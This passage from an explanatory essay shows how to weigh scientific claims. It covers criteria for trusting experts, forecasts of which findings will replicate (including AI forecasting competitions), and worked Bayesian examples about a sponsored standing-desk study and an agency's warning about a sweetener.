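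Some of these criteria would have been easier than others to apply to the tobacco industry. In 1954, Little would have done well on expertise, since he was a prominent scientist. The committee failed on honesty because cigarette makers funded it, which anybody could have worked out from its name. The selective use of evidence was harder to spot without reading the literature, and the companies kept their internal findings secret. Responsiveness to criticism takes time to judge, because a refusal to answer looks like ordinary disagreement at first. The companies' failure to respond became clear as they kept calling the case unproven for decades.

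But the advice to suspend judgement would have suited the companies well. In 1954 the evidence against smoking was strong and growing, but specialists hadn't yet reached a consensus, and the industry wanted the question to look open. A smoker using Anderson's criteria would have ignored the committee, but would not have learned from them that cigarettes cause cancer. The criteria would have given a clear answer ten years later, when the US Surgeon General's advisers concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men.

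Smokers in 1954 could have protected themselves by quitting before they were sure that cigarettes cause cancer. Even someone who thought there was only a 30% chance of this had an excellent reason to quit. Manufactured doubt does the most harm when people think they have to be sure before they act.

Anderson's criteria have other weaknesses. The top of her scale relies on prizes, grants and citations, but the ReproSci project found that prestige is a poor guide to whether an untested finding is right. Prestige is a better guide to who knows the field's opinion, and she mostly uses it for that. A conflict of interest also doesn't prove that a claim is false. The Competitive Enterprise Institute funded a website disputing global warming, which is a good reason to distrust its summaries of climate science. But its point about the order's protection for dissenters is correct, as anyone can check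 in the order's text.

Anderson's greatest worry is that people won't use the criteria fairly. She describes an experiment by Dan Kahan and colleagues, who showed people photographs and impressive credentials of supposed climate experts. When the experts said that global warming was a high risk, 89% of people with egalitarian, communal values considered them trustworthy and knowledgeable, compared with 23% of people with hierarchical, individualist values. When the same experts called the risk low, 51% of the first group and 86% of the second did. Differences this large suggest that many people settled on a conclusion before deciding which experts to trust, though it is reasonable to trust people slightly less when they say something that seems unlikely. One partial remedy is to decide which sources are competent before finding out what they concluded.

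### Can people predict what will replicate?

When nobody has tried to replicate a finding, a reader might ask whether specialists expect it to replicate. SCORE collected such forecasts for 3,000 papers in two ways. In Replication Markets, people traded assets whose value depended on whether findings replicated, and the organisers treated the prices as forecasts. In repliCATS, groups discussed each paper and the organisers combined their estimates.

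The Center for Open Science reports that the two methods were right 76% and 78% of the time, but these figures are a little flattering because each is the method's most favourable result. In *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science*, Mody and colleagues scored the forecasts against 37 replications in several ways. The median accuracy was 73% for Replication Markets and 68% for repliCATS, or about 27 and 25 correct forecasts out of 37.

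A coin toss would be right half the time, and predicting failure every time would be right for about 51% of SCORE's papers, since about 49% replicated. The forecasters did better than either, and a coin would get 25 or more out of 37 right only about 2% of the time. If forecasts are right 73% of the time, whether they predict success or failure, a favourable one has a likelihood ratio of 0.73/0.27, or 2.7. It would raise the chance of a successful replication from 50% to 73%, and an unfavourable one would lower it to 27%.

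Forecasting whether a claim will replicate may not require much experience. *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims*, which used early papers about COVID-19, found that beginners and experienced forecasters both did somewhat better than chance, with no significant difference between them.

*Across the social sciences, half of research doesn't replicate* (2026), a news story in *Science*, was gloomier, saying that "there's no reliable way to tell in advance which ones will falter". That is consistent with the forecasters' results if "reliable" means accurate enough to judge a particular paper, since even a forecaster with 73% accuracy is wrong about more than one paper in four. But such forecasts would still help a funder decide which of 100 findings to retest first.

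The failure of SCORE's three automated AI methods is another reason for pessimism. Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026) report in *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* that the methods matched the general spread of human judgements moderately well but couldn't distinguish findings that replicated from those that didn't.

Newer systems have done better. The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* describes a public competition that began in 2025. The competition used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50% gives a score of 0.25.

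| Round | Claims scored | Teams that beat 0.25 | Replicated, top-rated fifth | Replicated, bottom-rated fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 132 | 0 of 10 | 4 points above the bottom fifth | not stated |
| 2 | 130 | 15 of 15 | 78% | 33% |
| 3 | 41 | 8 of 15 | 61% | 29% |

The claims in the third round came from a different project, on health behaviour, and replicated less often than those in the earlier rounds. The models' forecasts still distinguished stronger claims from weaker ones, but the most confident forecasts were too confident. So a good automated forecast is now worth some attention, as long as the reader doesn't take its stated probability literally.

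### Working through a new study

Suppose a newspaper reports on a study that found office workers have more ideas when they use standing desks. The study had 180 participants and appeared in a respected psychology journal, and a company that makes the desks paid for it.

Readers can start by working out the level of the claim. If it is a single finding, the default is about a 50% chance that the effect is real, and the true effect is probably less than half as large as reported.

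People can next check whether anyone who would have been happy to prove the claim wrong has tested it. FORRT's *Making Replications Count* offers free tools for this, including a Replication Atlas searchable by title or author and a browser extension that shows known replications beside search results. A new study will usually have no known replications. In that case, the only people known to have tested the claim had a sponsor who wanted it to be true, and the lack of a refutation is almost no evidence for it.

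If a published positive finding would otherwise have an even chance of being true, a reader can put the chance somewhat below half when the manufacturer paid for the study, or a little higher than that if the study was a registered report. Suppose an ordinary published positive result has a likelihood ratio of 2.7, as in the earlier example of publication bias. A finding that is at even odds after such a result must have started at 1 to 2.7. A positive result paid for by the manufacturer might have a ratio of only 1.5, though that figure is a guess, because the company would have been slower to publish a negative one. The odds then rise only to 1.5 to 2.7, a probability of 36%.

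An independent replication would provide much stronger evidence. With 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate, a success would raise the probability from 36% to 90%, and a failure would lower it to about 10%. But as van Aert and colleagues found with SCORE, one replication may be inconclusive. In the meantime, an employer shouldn't replace 500 desks because of this study, but a worker who would enjoy standing loses nothing by trying a standing desk.

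### Working through an agency's statement

Suppose a national health agency announces that a common sweetener damages the liver and advises people to avoid it. The advice may be only a precaution, so a reader deciding whether to believe the claim should look for the agency's own estimate of how likely the damage is.

People also need to check what kind of support the agency's claim has, which may be one study, several replicated findings or a consensus. Reviews, surveys of specialists and statements from scientific academies can help show which. Health agencies in other countries can help too because they answer to different politicians, although they may all have copied the same review.

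People can also go by whether scientists with opposing interests have examined a claim. The sweetener's makers want it to be harmless, while sugar producers would benefit if it weren't. A result that survives criticism from scientists on both sides deserves more weight than one that only one side has examined.

The reader can then compare the agency with the specialists:

| What specialists think | How to treat the agency's claim |
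|---|---|
| Nearly all agree with the agency | Give it the probability the consensus deserves, about 99% for a cautious claim |
| They are divided | Treat it as one informed opinion, even if the agency calls it a fact |
| Nearly all disagree with the agency | Start from the consensus and ask what made the agency depart from it |

In the last and hardest case, nearly all specialists think the sweetener is harmless, so the agency's claim that it is harmful starts with a probability of about 1%. Suppose the agency's own scientists reviewed new data, and such a review would contradict a mistaken consensus 40% of the time and a correct one 2% of the time. The announcement is then 20 times as likely if the sweetener is harmful as if it is harmless, which raises the probability of harm to about 17%. If a minister ordered the announcement and would have done so whatever the data showed, it is not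 evidence of harm, and the probability stays at about 1%.

A reader can often tell these situations apart by checking whether the agency has named new evidence that others can examine, whether its scientists took part, and whether its leadership has just changed. An agency sometimes has evidence that journals have not published, as the FDA did about antidepressants, but it can publish that evidence. At 17%, someone who can easily switch to another sweetener might as well do so while specialists examine the data, but at 1% there is little reason to switch.
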